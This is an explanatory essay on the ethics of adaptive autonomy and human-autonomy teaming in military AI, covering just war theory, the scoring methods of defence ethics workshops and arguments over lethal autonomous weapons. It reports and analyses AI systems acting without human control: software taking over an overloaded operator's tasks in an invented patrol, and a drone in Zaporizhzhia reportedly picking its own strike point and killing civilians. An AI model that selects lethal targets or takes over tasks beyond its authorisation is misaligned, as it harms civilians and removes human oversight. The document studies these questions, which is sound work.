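# The Ethics of Adaptive Autonomy and Human-Autonomy Teaming in Defence

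## Adaptive autonomy, human-autonomy teams and the ethics of war

In adaptive autonomy, a machine changes how much it does by itself in response to its human operator's state or the situation. This appeals to armed forces because one person can then supervise several machines at once. Engineers call the people and machines together a human-autonomy team. The moral questions about such teams come partly from the centuries-old ethics of war and partly from much newer research on how people behave when a machine does some of their work. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) lists both among the speakers' fields at a 2019 defence workshop in Canberra.

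### An invented case: the four-aircraft patrol

In this invented case, an air force operator aboard a crewed surveillance aircraft supervises four armed uncrewed aircraft patrolling a busy strait while a friendly supply ship passes through. On a quiet day, the software flies the four aircraft, keeps them apart and reports what their sensors pick up. The operator identifies each contact on her screen, decides which contacts need a closer look and chooses which aircraft to send. None of the four can release a weapon without her approval.

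Then a dozen small boats, most of them fishing boats, leave the shore at once, and one aircraft loses its radio link. Unanswered prompts pile up on her screen. The software detects the delay, classes her as overloaded and takes over two of her jobs, labelling the boats and sending the three aircraft still in contact to look at them. A minute later it marks one boat as a probable attacker and recommends a strike. She has perhaps twenty seconds before the boat comes within range of the supply ship, and she has not looked at it herself.

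Parts of human-autonomy teaming already exist. The Australian Department of Defence's *Key milestone in development of Australian made combat drone* (2025) reports a demonstration at Woomera, South Australia, in which a single operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, an airborne radar aircraft, took control of two uncrewed MQ-28 Ghost Bats for a mission against an airborne target. The announcement does not describe how the operator and the software split the work.

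### Autonomy, teams and loops

An autonomous system, as the term is used here, is a machine that, once started, selects and carries out some actions without further human instruction. The patrol aircraft, for example, fly autonomously but do not fire autonomously. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, but it distinguishes automation, which follows pre-programmed rules, from autonomy, which involves learning, adaptation and reasoning. This distinction is useful to engineers but rather awkward for ethics, because a gun that fires by itself can kill the wrong person whether its rules are fixed or learned. The definition used here therefore covers both kinds of system.

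A human-autonomy team is one or more people and one or more autonomous systems that depend on each other to reach a shared goal. The operator needs the aircraft to search the whole strait, and the aircraft cannot fire without her. In the teams that Hagos and colleagues describe, people delegate tasks to the machines and keep overall control of the mission.

A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks options, such as targets, while a human formally decides. It need not move or shoot anything. The patrol software acts as decision support when it recommends a strike, even though it was directing aircraft on its own a minute earlier.

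Military writers also classify human control by the person's place in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must approve an action before the machine takes it. A human on the loop can stop the machine, which otherwise acts without approval. Humans are out of the loop when nobody can step in once the machine has started, or nobody is watching. People often apply these terms to whole weapons, but they fit single tasks better. During the rush of boats, the operator is in the loop for firing because the system cannot launch a missile without her approval. She is on the loop for labelling, which continues unless she corrects it, and out of the loop for the aircraft with the dead radio link. Having a human in the loop for firing is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because she would be approving a strike based on a label that nobody has checked.

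### Two meanings of "adaptive"

In one sense of "adaptive", work moves between human and machine, as in the patrol example. This is adaptive autonomy because the software makes the change; if only the operator could make it, engineers would call it adaptable autonomy. In the other sense, the machine's own behaviour changes through learning. A learning system's behaviour is shaped by data, and some of these systems continue to learn after they enter service.

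Machine learning and changes in the division of labour between humans and machines can each happen without the other. A simple counter of unanswered prompts could trigger the takeover in the strait without any learning, and an image classifier could keep learning for years while the division of labour stayed the same.

When work moves from the operator to the machine, the moral question is about authority. The operator did not agree at that moment to give up labelling the boats, and she may not have noticed that she had lost the job. Perhaps she accepted the rule that triggers the handover during her training, in which case much depends on how well she understood it. The problem is worse because the machine takes over when she is least able to check what it does. But leaving the job with her could also harm people. An overloaded operator may mislabel a fishing boat that the software would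 have labelled correctly, so refusing to build the handover is not automatically the cautious choice.

When software keeps learning in service, earlier test results may no longer apply to it. Suppose testers spend six months establishing that the patrol software can tell fishing boats from attack craft. By month seven, the software in use is no longer quite what they tested, and someone has to explain why the old results still count. The operator has a similar problem, because she learned when to trust the software's labels on past patrols, and the way it labels boats may have changed since.

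A system that learned from earlier patrols when to take over would raise both questions. Neither the operator nor the testers could say with confidence who would do what on a given day.

### Three kinds of system in 2026

Close-in ship defence is the oldest of the three. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980, can search for incoming missiles, track them, open fire and check whether it has hit, all without a command for each shot. The crew switch on the automatic mode and can order it to hold fire, which puts them on the loop, but they have only seconds to intervene. Phalanx follows fixed rules, so Hagos and colleagues would presumably call it automation, yet it selects and fires at targets by itself. Navies have accepted it for decades, partly because its targets are mostly missiles over open water, with nobody aboard.

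Uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed ones are further from routine service. Australia's is the Ghost Bat, built by Boeing. In December 2025 the government committed about A$1.4 billion to make it fully operational and ordered six aircraft of an improved model, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025). The same release announced the Ghost Bat's first live missile shot, which destroyed a target drone while the aircraft flew as wingman to a Wedgetail and a Super Hornet fighter. Arthur's *Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones* (2026) reports that the air force is on track to have ten operational aircraft by 2028. The Royal Australian Air Force also presents the aircraft as a way to investigate how much autonomy to allow, and which forms of human-machine teaming will meet Australia's legal and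 ethical obligations.

The Ghost Bat has since dropped its first bomb. It autonomously launched, flew and manoeuvred to a release position, then struck a designated ground target after a Boeing operator at a ground station authorised the strike, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026).

The American counterpart is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), which comes in two types, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril. Both have production contracts, although they were still being tested at the end of 2026. The U.S. Air Force wants more than 150 by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). An FQ-42 arrived at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in September 2026 for further test and evaluation (Stassis,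 2026, *General Atomics delivers FQ-42 Vengeance to Nevada air base*). Stassis also reports that the Secretary of the Air Force expects at least 500 autonomous aircraft of all kinds in service by 2032. Both types have fired missiles in tests, the FQ-44 in July 2026 and the FQ-42 in November, and a joint exercise was due in December (Airforce Technology, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*).

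The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes control over a CCA's missile in two ways. The air force promises that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that release remains exclusively a human decision. The general in charge of the programme then praises the aircraft's ability to carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the pilot decides whether to fire and the machine handles the mechanics. But how much the pilot has decided depends on how broad the parameters are, which the announcement does not specify. "Fire at that aircraft now" leaves the machine very little to decide, while "fire at anything hostile in this area for the next ten minutes" would leave it most of the important decisions.

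The CCA also shows that a machine's behaviour can change without any learning in flight. The U.S. Air Force buys the autonomy software separately from the aircraft, from a pool of six vendors, and wants software that it can update quickly and move between airframes. It plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. After an update, an aircraft could behave differently while looking identical to the pilot flying beside it, so the question of evidence also arises with ordinary software updates.

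Software that recommends targets attracts less public alarm than lethal autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's involvement. Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), an AFP report, describes such weapons as not yet widespread, though analysts note that Russia has used them in Ukraine and the United States in Iran. Targeting software is already widely deployed, according to Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, who worries that the humans overseeing it may approve its recommendations without properly checking them. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy says that American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in the 2026 war against Iran, or about one every 86 seconds around the clock. Because many people work on targets in parallel,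 this rate does not show how long anyone spent on each one, but it does explain why the concern about human oversight is pressing.

### The ethics of war

Just war theory, the main tradition in the ethics of war, judges the decision to go to war separately from conduct during it. *Jus ad bellum* covers the decision, including whether a state has a just cause, such as defence against invasion, whether it has tried the alternatives, and whether the war will do more harm than it prevents. *Jus in bello* covers conduct during the war. A state can pass either test and fail the other, for example by shelling hospitals in a justified war of self-defence.

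Four principles govern conduct, and the operator in the strait has to apply all of them in her twenty seconds.

- Distinction: direct attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. She may strike a missile boat and not the trawler beside it.
- Proportionality: do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Sinking one supply launch does not justify killing thirty passengers on the ferry alongside.
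- Necessity: use force only where a legitimate military purpose requires it. If the attacker has already turned for home with its engine failing, sinking it may achieve nothing.
- Precautions: take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians. If there is time to send an aircraft for a closer look, she should send it.

Proportionality in wartime requires a commander to weigh civilian lives against the value of an attack to the campaign, using the facts available at the time. These are different kinds of value, and the principle does not compare deaths on each side or set a fixed number. Devitt and colleagues note that proportionality, distinction and military necessity have no direct equivalent outside the military, so defence needs its own requirements. A general code of AI ethics that calls for fairness and transparency does not help the operator in the ferry case.

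Philosophers disagree about whom these principles protect. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the best-known modern statement of the traditional view. On this view, soldiers on both sides may attack each other, whichever side is in the right, because each poses a threat to the other. Most of them did not choose the war, many are conscripts, and nearly all believe their government's account of it. Political leaders are therefore responsible for starting an unjust war, while soldiers are responsible only for how they fight.

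Jeff McMahan rejects this in *Killing in War* (2009), the central work of the revisionist school. A bank robber does not gain a right to shoot a guard who draws a gun to stop him, and McMahan sees no reason why war should be different. In his view, people become liable to attack when they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, so soldiers who defend their country against aggression have not lost their right to life. The aggressors who kill them do wrong even if they harm no civilians.

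Seth Lazar's "The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War" (2010) sets out a problem for the revisionist view. Some soldiers on the unjust side contribute very little to the war, while some civilians contribute quite a lot through taxes, votes or work. If a small share of responsibility is enough to make someone liable to attack, many civilians become fair targets. If it takes a large share, many soldiers stop being fair targets, and even a just war becomes very hard to fight. Revisionists reply, for instance, that killing civilians would seldom achieve anything and would harm many who bear no responsibility. Walzer's view avoids the dilemma, but only by treating young conscripts and eager volunteers alike.

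The difference affects what the patrol's operator needs to know. On Walzer's account, she needs to know what the boat is and what it is doing, which sensors can at least in principle detect. On McMahan's, whether the boat's crew are liable also depends on the justice of the war and on what they could have known about it. Neither a camera nor the operator at her console can observe this, so the difficulty applies to her as much as to the software.

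McMahan separates the morality of war from the law of war. He accepts that the law should treat soldiers equally, and does not want courts to apply his theory to them. Both sides in a war usually claim to be the just one, no impartial judge is available while they fight, and a law that gave rights only to just fighters would lead each side to treat the other as criminals. On his view, a soldier in an invading army who follows the rules is legally but not morally permitted to kill a defender.

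The law can also forbid acts that seem morally justified. A villager in civilian clothes who ambushes troops on their way to massacre his neighbours may be prosecuted because he is not a lawful combatant, though few people would say he did wrong. On the usual reading, the law also lets soldiers kill enemy fighters whom they could have captured at no risk, which many moral philosophers would forbid. If the operator approves the strike based on a label she had no time to check, a lawyer may conclude that she took every feasible precaution in the twenty seconds she had. Whether anyone should have put her in that position is a separate question for the people who designed the patrol.

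## How defence workshops collect and sort moral concerns

Defence organisations have used workshops to identify which moral concerns the designers of a system like the strait patrol need to address. The Ethical AI for Defence workshop ran in Canberra from 30 July to 1 August 2019. Its organisers published their procedure in detail, including the scores a concern had to reach to count.

Three bodies planned the workshop: Plan Jericho, an innovation programme of the Royal Australian Air Force; the Defence Science and Technology Group, the defence department's research arm; and a research centre for trusted autonomous systems. The 104 attendees came from 45 organisations, including the armed services, universities, Boeing, BAE Systems, Thales and the International Committee of the Red Cross. According to Devitt and colleagues, the aim was to develop a practical, evidence-based ethical method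 for AI projects in defence.

### Turning a worry into a hypothesis

Participants sat in groups at eight tables, each with one military use of AI to discuss, such as applying force, protecting troops or managing personnel. Speakers briefed them on military decision-making, human factors and civilian AI principles. After each briefing, each group picked an ethical problem, searched the web for evidence about it and typed hypotheses into BetterBeliefs, an online platform that works somewhat like Facebook or Reddit.

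A hypothesis had to be a simple claim that a reasonable person could accept or reject. The organisers suggested words such as "ought", "permitted" and "never", and their sample hypothesis was that dogs ought to be the only companion animals allowed in the cabin on domestic flights. They encouraged people to post radical ideas, and even ideas they did not believe. Anyone could vote a hypothesis up or down, attach evidence for or against it, and rate other people's evidence out of five stars. The evidence ranged from Wikipedia articles to peer-reviewed papers.

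The platform suited a room full of officers. In its earlier uses, people low in an organisation's hierarchy had contributed more than their superiors, and quieter participants had liked being able to work out an idea without competing to speak. The organisers also opened it before the event and kept it open until the end of August so that people could contribute from elsewhere.

Even so, only 56 of the 104 attendees used it. They added 84 hypotheses and 227 pieces of evidence, rated evidence 637 times and cast 964 votes. Each hypothesis averaged about 2.7 pieces of evidence and 11.5 votes, which is thin. Devitt and colleagues call the data patchy.

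### The filter

A hypothesis passed if it had a weight of evidence above 7, a degree of belief above 0.8, more than two items of evidence and more than eleven contributors. These cut-offs were discretionary. Devitt, Pearce and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Bayesian social platform for inclusive and evidence-based decision making* that decision-makers set the thresholds for belief and evidence with sliders, and may want higher ones when a decision is risky or expensive.

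Suppose a participant with the strait patrol in mind had posted this invented hypothesis: "Software that takes over an operator's task ought to record when and why it did so." Fourteen people vote, thirteen of them in favour. Degree of belief runs from 0 (nobody believes it) to 1 (certainty). The platform's statistical methods are not public, but one standard formula reproduces all nine sample scores that Devitt and colleagues print from an event in 2018:

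degree of belief = (votes in favour + 1) / (all votes + 2)

Here the formula gives 14/16, or about 0.88. The added numbers pull small samples towards 0.5, so a hypothesis with two votes in favour and none against scores 0.75 instead of 1. The filter allowed little dissent. With twelve voters, one vote against leaves a hypothesis above 0.8, but two bring it below that threshold.

Weight of evidence combines the amount of evidence with its quality and has no upper limit. A simplified version of the calculation adds the average star rating of each item that supports the hypothesis and subtracts that of each item that refutes it. Three supporting items with average ratings of 4, 3.5 and 3 give a weight of 10.5, and the hypothesis meets every criterion.

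Suppose someone posts a harder claim: "Software ought never to take over an operator's task unless she agrees at that moment." Thirty people argue over it and vote 18 to 12 in favour. They find four good sources on each side, with ratings that add up to 16 for and 15.5 against.

| Condition | Needed to pass | Record the takeover | Never take over without consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of evidence | above 7 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
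| Degree of belief | above 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Items of evidence | more than 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Contributors | more than 11 | 14 | 30 |

The consent hypothesis drew twice as many people as the other hypothesis and more than twice as much evidence, yet it drops out. Even if a larger majority, 27 of the 30, had voted in favour and matched the other hypothesis's degree of belief, its weight of evidence would still have been 0.5. Devitt and colleagues acknowledge that refuting evidence counteracts supporting evidence in the workshop's scoring, which leaves contentious hypotheses close to zero. A hypothesis that nobody researched also scores close to zero. The organisers asked participants to look for evidence on both sides, but doing so made it less likely that the claim would be kept.

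Such a filter seems likely to favour engineering concerns that people already agree on over disputed moral questions. Few people will look for evidence that a weapon should go untested, but there are serious arguments on both sides, and probably always will be, about whether a machine may overrule or kill a person. The published results are consistent with this inference, since none of the workshop's twenty topics explicitly addresses whether a machine may choose whom to kill. However, the organisers chose a wide range of military uses so that autonomous weapons would not dominate the discussion, which could also explain the omission. They also left the rejected hypotheses out of their report, so readers cannot check which kinds of claim failed.

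The platform lets organisers keep disputed hypotheses. It sorts hypotheses into four boxes: green for those with enough belief and evidence, red for popular claims with little evidence, amber for well-evidenced claims that few people believe, and white for contentious ones. In their paper on the platform, Devitt and colleagues treat controversy as useful evidence for a decision-maker. The workshop report carried forward only the green box and set the rest aside for further study. The organisers could have published the white box as a list of questions on which informed people disagree, which might have been more valuable for an ethics workshop than the green box.

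Part of the platform's justification for counting votes is the Condorcet jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority of three is right about 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. But if each voter's chance is only 40 per cent, a majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time. The theorem gives little support to the votes in Canberra, because people who shared a table, heard the same briefings and started from hypotheses the organisers had posted in advance were hardly independent. Nor does anyone have a set of correct answers to moral questions that would show whether these voters were better than chance.

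### Five facets and twenty topics

In addition to using the filter, the organisers consulted defence bodies after the workshop and compared the hypotheses with existing frameworks for AI ethics. They used all of this to draw up twenty topics under five headings, which they call facets. In the table, T marks topics relevant to people and machines working as a team, and A marks topics relevant to adaptive or learning systems.

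| Facet | Question | Topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibility | Who is responsible for AI? | education (T), command (T, A) |
| Governance | How is AI controlled? | effectiveness, integration (T), transparency (T), human factors (T), scope (T), confidence (T), resilience (A) |
| Trust | How can AI be trusted? | sovereign capability, safety (A), supply chain, test and evaluation (A), misuse and risks, authority pathway (T), data subjects |
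| Law | How can AI be used lawfully? | protected symbols and surrender, de-escalation |
| Traceability | How are the actions of AI recorded? | explainability (T), accountability (T) |

The label "scope" refers to relying on a machine too much or too little, and "confidence" refers to whether a machine should report how certain its outputs are. "Authority pathway" covers software that helps a commander reach a lawful decision before firing. "Data subjects" are the military staff whose records feed personnel systems. "Sovereign capability" refers to the worry that Australia might depend on foreign suppliers.

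Some disagreement remained in the discussion of these topics. Under "command", participants could not settle whether the person in charge of an AI system is the one who wrote the algorithm, bought the system, deployed it or relied on it. Under "scope", Devitt and colleagues warn that giving a human the final decision does not guarantee safety in a complex system, because people also make mistakes, particularly when acting quickly. According to the discussion of safety, testing offers only limited guarantees once an adaptive system meets conditions that nobody foresaw. These points are substantial, but they are mostly questions and cautions that a project manager can note without changing anything.

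### Limits of the Canberra exercise

The organisers gave participants examples of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems but no definition of either. This kept the discussion broad, but it also means that two people who voted for the same hypothesis may have been thinking of different systems, for example a missile and software that orders spare parts.

The omission of command is a more serious gap. The organisers took the topics for the eight discussion tables from the Australian military's own list of what forces do in war, but left out command because it overlaps with everything else and might have confused civilians. They admit that this was "somewhat controversial", since there is significant evidence that AI will affect command more than any other function. Who directs whom is also one of the central questions about a human-autonomy team. Command still appeared as a topic in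 the results, but no table was assigned to discuss it.

Machine ethics, the study of how a machine might apply moral principles, was not a focus either. Devitt and colleagues recommend it for later work and ask any project that attempts it to specify which ethical theory it relies on. They also state that their report conveys the views of participants at a single workshop and is not Australian government policy.

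Kate Devitt, the report's lead author and one of the workshop's two lead planners, co-designed the BetterBeliefs platform at Queensland University of Technology. The university owned the intellectual property and licensed it to a company of which she was chief executive. She told participants about this interest, obtained her employer's approval and supplied the platform as a free trial. These steps deal reasonably well with the financial conflict of interest. However, she had also helped to build the filter, used it and wrote up the results, so she was not ideally placed to judge whether it had filtered out the wrong things.

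The platform has since had other military users. *BetterBeliefs*, its provider's entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, lists breakout events at a 2023 summit in The Hague on responsible military AI, where subjects included armed drones and using AI to reduce civilian harm.

### A standing panel and a research workshop

Britain instead uses a small panel that meets occasionally and does not score anything. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) cover the panel's eleventh meeting, which the ministry's chief scientific adviser chaired on 3 December 2025. The members present included academics, an engineer from BAE Systems and the head of Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons.

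On human-machine teaming, members worried that AI could leave people fewer chances to influence what a system produces. They said the ministry must establish ways for the human to disagree with the machine. This was a discussion point, not a formal recommendation, but it is more specific than most of what came out of Canberra. The guest speaker, Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, similarly argued that a false output from a decision-support system harms someone only if a person accepts it and acts on it, so safeguards should concentrate on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the system's outputs.

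The operator in the strait can already disagree by refusing to approve the strike. But she has twenty seconds and has not looked at the boat herself, so her only grounds for refusing are a general unease about the software. To give her a real way to disagree, the designers would have to show her the camera picture behind the label, or let her send another aircraft to look while there is still time. Someone decides most of this months earlier, when they lay out the screen and set the range at which the alarm sounds.

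The panel also discussed the danger that armed forces could gradually rearrange their legal and ethical checks to suit the requirements of machines, making human oversight secondary without anyone having chosen that. Debates about decision support can miss this because they tend to look at one system at a time. The Canberra platform would probably have struggled to capture the concern too, since a trend over many years is hard to put into one sentence for people to vote on.

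One weakness of a panel is that it depends on the ministry to convene it. This panel had not met since February 2025. The ministry was reorganising and had not yet confirmed who would chair the panel. Members asked to meet more often.

Australia's more recent effort looks more like an academic seminar. The Centre for Defence Leadership and Ethics (CDLE), part of the Australian Defence College, held its first Military Ethics Workshop on 24 October 2025. The account in The Forge, a defence department website, gives the date only as "Friday 24 October". The year comes from the Australian Defence College's *Inaugural CDLE Ethics Conference* (2025) programme, which places the centre's conference on the Wednesday and Thursday of that week.

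Here researchers presented work they had already done. Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had tested whether software that labels objects on a screen improves ethical decisions, by having people decide whether to shoot in simulated scenarios. In straightforward cases, where people were already confident, the labels made little difference either way. This is a reason to moderate both hopes and fears about such software, but it leaves open what happens in an unclear case like the fishing boats, where a label would matter most. Zena Assaad argued that decision-support systems add new risks to the decision to use force, such as dependence on particular software and unpredictable interactions between systems. Other papers discussed what soldiers consent to when they accept the risk of death, and the excuses people make for war crimes.

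The format suits questions that a vote would oversimplify, but it does not oblige anyone to act on the answers. Canberra's organisers did produce a checklist, a risk matrix and an assurance plan for developers. People at the centre's own conference that week were wary of such tools. The Forge's *Moral courage and leadership excellence* reports that they considered ethical thinking "not a checklist" but a skill that people develop through dialogue, questioning and reflection. They also wanted personnel to know enough to question and challenge technological tools, which is close to the British panel's point about disagreement. The two approaches do address different people, since a checklist that helps an engineer with a delivery date would probably be unusable for an officer with seconds to decide.

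### Do these exercises only legitimise decisions already taken?

A sceptic could say that this process legitimises decisions that defence organisations have already made. The organisers in Canberra had an interest in developing or using military AI, and they asked participants how to do so ethically but hardly asked whether to do so. The report's opening summary warns that adopting AI too early could cause harm, but also that adopting it too slowly could put Australia at a military disadvantage. The filter then removed the most disputed claims. The sponsors could afterwards cite the attendance of 104 people from 45 organisations, including the Red Cross, although those people did not necessarily approve of the results.

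The British minutes also give the sceptic some support. Members described ethics as "an enabler" that allows faster progress, and suggested that the UK Ministry of Defence should focus on the ethical risks of not using AI. Those risks are real, as the case of the overloaded operator shows. But a panel that starts by assuming ethics speeds progress may find it awkward to recommend stopping.

A common argument is that ethics does most good early, while a design is still easy to change. Tara Roberson, Devitt and colleagues make this case in a 2022 article about Athena AI, Australian software that warns operators when a person or object is protected from attack. Legal reviews of new weapons typically come late in the purchasing process, when there is little room to rework a design. When the Athena team started in 2018, ethical decision-making was one of its measures of the product's success.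 A former military legal officer wrote scenarios involving hard decisions on limited intelligence. Philosophers, lawyers and human factors specialists then worked with the developers on how the law of war might translate into code, and produced a 70-page framework that the team reviews every six months. The team also keeps a list of ethical risks, names a person responsible for dealing with each one, and reviews the list at every project milestone.

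This is a good answer to the claim that ethics workshops change nothing. It is weaker as a defence of the Canberra workshop, because Athena's ethical work began before the workshop and some of the methods in the Canberra report came out of the Athena project. The article's authors also include Stephen Bornstein, of the company that makes Athena, and two of the Canberra report's authors. They leave a robust review of the design to later testing, and say that the reputation Athena AI gained through the process has led to business growth. A supporter would take that growth as proof that ethics pays, while the sceptic would see it as the original complaint restated.

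Both sides can be right, because they are discussing different decisions. Early ethical work can change how a team builds a system even when the decision to build it is not open to debate. The Athena article describes a product that ethical advice shaped but did not stop. To answer the sceptic fully, a workshop would need the authority to recommend against a system, and its organisers would need to publish the objections that did not win a majority.

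## Whether a machine may choose whom to attack

Philosophers and lawyers have argued for well over a decade about whether a machine may choose whom to attack. The dispute concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves. The strait patrol would become such a weapon if its designers stopped requiring the operator's approval, perhaps because they thought twenty seconds was too short for her to add anything.

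### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit the wall of an apartment building near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city close to the front line. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men aged 41 and 48. On 24 August the New York Times reported that the drone's onboard software had chosen the target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises that report, attributes the account to Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage.

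According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, human operators launched a mass-produced Molniya drone towards a petrol station. Its software, trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks, then picked the exact aim point. The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach and exploded near people sheltering below.

The deaths are well established, but the claim about the software depends on Ukrainian findings. Times reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Each contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that can run image recognition, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographed hardware was its product. This shows what Russia has been putting into such drones, but not what one of them did on 6 July. The lack of antennas for remote control proves little by itself. *Rosja testuje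 nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in Rzeczpospolita, points out that the drone could have been following a pre-programmed route. The best evidence is the computers' unencrypted contents, where investigators say they found terrain images and code specifying which classes of object to attack.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls this the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. In Rzeczpospolita's account, her claim depends on the findings holding up, a condition Tom's Hardware omits. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) also omits the word "civilian" and reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. This broader claim still covers only Russia; according to Tom's Hardware, Ukrainian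 quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

If the Ukrainian account is right, the software chose an object rather than a person, and three people died because the drone hit a building it should have flown over. Better target recognition would not have saved them. People had already made the worst decision, which was to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said that machines are now "making decisions to strike". Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the same weapon as a pre-programmed tool that its makers had trained to follow particular objects. Philosophers also disagree about whether such weapons make decisions or are only tools.

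Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, an opinion article about the strike, accepts the use of such weapons against military targets but calls for an enforceable ban on using them against civilians. It acknowledges that the law already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians with any weapon. Such a ban would not settle whether a machine may choose among lawful targets.

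### Acting for the right reasons

A common objection to autonomous weapons is that they cannot reliably tell a soldier from a civilian. This may be true today, but better sensors and software could in principle solve the problem. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an objection that would hold even if the technology improved. According to *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a Philosophical Disquisitions blog post about their paper, they found earlier objections contingent, meaning dependent on shortcomings in the technology.

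1. It is wrong to hand life-and-death decisions to something that cannot act for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons at all, because it has no beliefs or attitudes about what counts for or against killing someone.
3. There is therefore a serious moral objection to letting a machine choose whom to kill, even if it chooses as well as a human would.

One of their illustrations is a sociopathic soldier who kills only lawful targets but doesn't care that he is ending a life. An army that recruited such men as a matter of policy would disturb most people, and a machine resembles him in lacking any regard for the life it ends.

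Part of the unease about the sociopath surely comes from suspecting that he will do something terrible when nobody is watching. If we stipulate that he never will, the remaining objection feels weaker, since the enemy soldier he shoots is no worse off than if a decent man had shot him with regret.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser do not claim that their objection is always decisive. They discuss a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. Such a mine would choose its victims without the right reasons, a fault that an ordinary mine avoids only because it does not choose at all. Yet they accept that the new mine would be an improvement because it would spare civilians. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* counters the objection with a similar point, that deploying machines may preserve human life. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply in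 *Res Publica*, rejects the objection altogether.

A different reply to the critics is that the reasons for an attack need to come from the person using the weapon. Nobody objects that a rifle has no reasons, because the person firing it has them. Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar, says that autonomous weapons do not decide anything and only carry out targeting rules that humans programmed into them. Thompson Chengeta, another lawyer, answers that if a machine makes all the critical decisions without human control, people have delegated the judgement to it.

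Both can be right about different weapons. A commander who sends a missile against a particular warship has reasons for sinking that ship. One who releases a weapon to attack anything hostile within fifty kilometres has reasons for the operation but none for attacking the particular people it kills. The objection therefore gets stronger as the order gets broader, and greater accuracy does not remove it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots would need to interpret and respond to human blame. Such a machine would respond to reasons in some sense, but correcting itself after a reprimand is far from caring about the person it targets.

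### Dignity and classification

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that nobody may legitimately delegate to an automated process the authority to kill a human being. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, objected that a person targeted by a machine has "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy".

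The argument that a machine wrongs the people it selects to kill, even when every one of them is a lawful target, rests on two premises. The first is that killing a person, even in a just war, respects that person's dignity only if someone who can recognise a human being has considered whether he or she should die. The second is that a machine that sorts sensor data cannot recognise a human being in that way.

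*Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) explains how a neural network sorts images of people into categories. Developers train the network on pictures labelled, for example, "enemy" or "not enemy". The network then processes a new picture as numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel, and returns a label with a percentage for its confidence. An armed system could attack once that percentage passed a set value. It might kill a man because his image closely enough resembled training images labelled "enemy", whatever he was doing or intending.

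Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons violate dignity through the process of targeting, not through the wounds they inflict, which shells and remotely piloted drones can inflict too. They say people deserve to be free from attack by systems that cannot weigh their moral worth. By this standard, much ordinary warfare is also wrong. A gunner firing at map coordinates twenty kilometres away does not weigh anyone's moral worth and offers no chance to appeal or surrender. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, say that critics have struggled to explain why being killed by a machine should differ morally from being killed by a human, and they test the objections against long-distance weapons that humans guide.

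The lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell argues that a human should be deciding at the moment a weapon takes effect, because that is the last chance to reconsider. MacIntosh, who defends autonomous "fire-and-forget" weapons, replies that a rule requiring human judgement up to the moment of impact would also forbid artillery, since nobody can call back an unguided shell once it has left the barrel.

In *Robots and Respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who opposes autonomous weapons, argues that attacking people with them fails to respect the enemy's humanity. He concedes that the strongest form of his case works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a commander's means of killing, the disrespect depends on convention, as with the treatment of corpses. Conventions can still matter a great deal. Mutilating the dead, for example, is a war crime even though it hurts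 nobody. But conventions change, and armies could come to see machine targeting as no more insulting than a mortar. Sparrow also grants that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually allowed.

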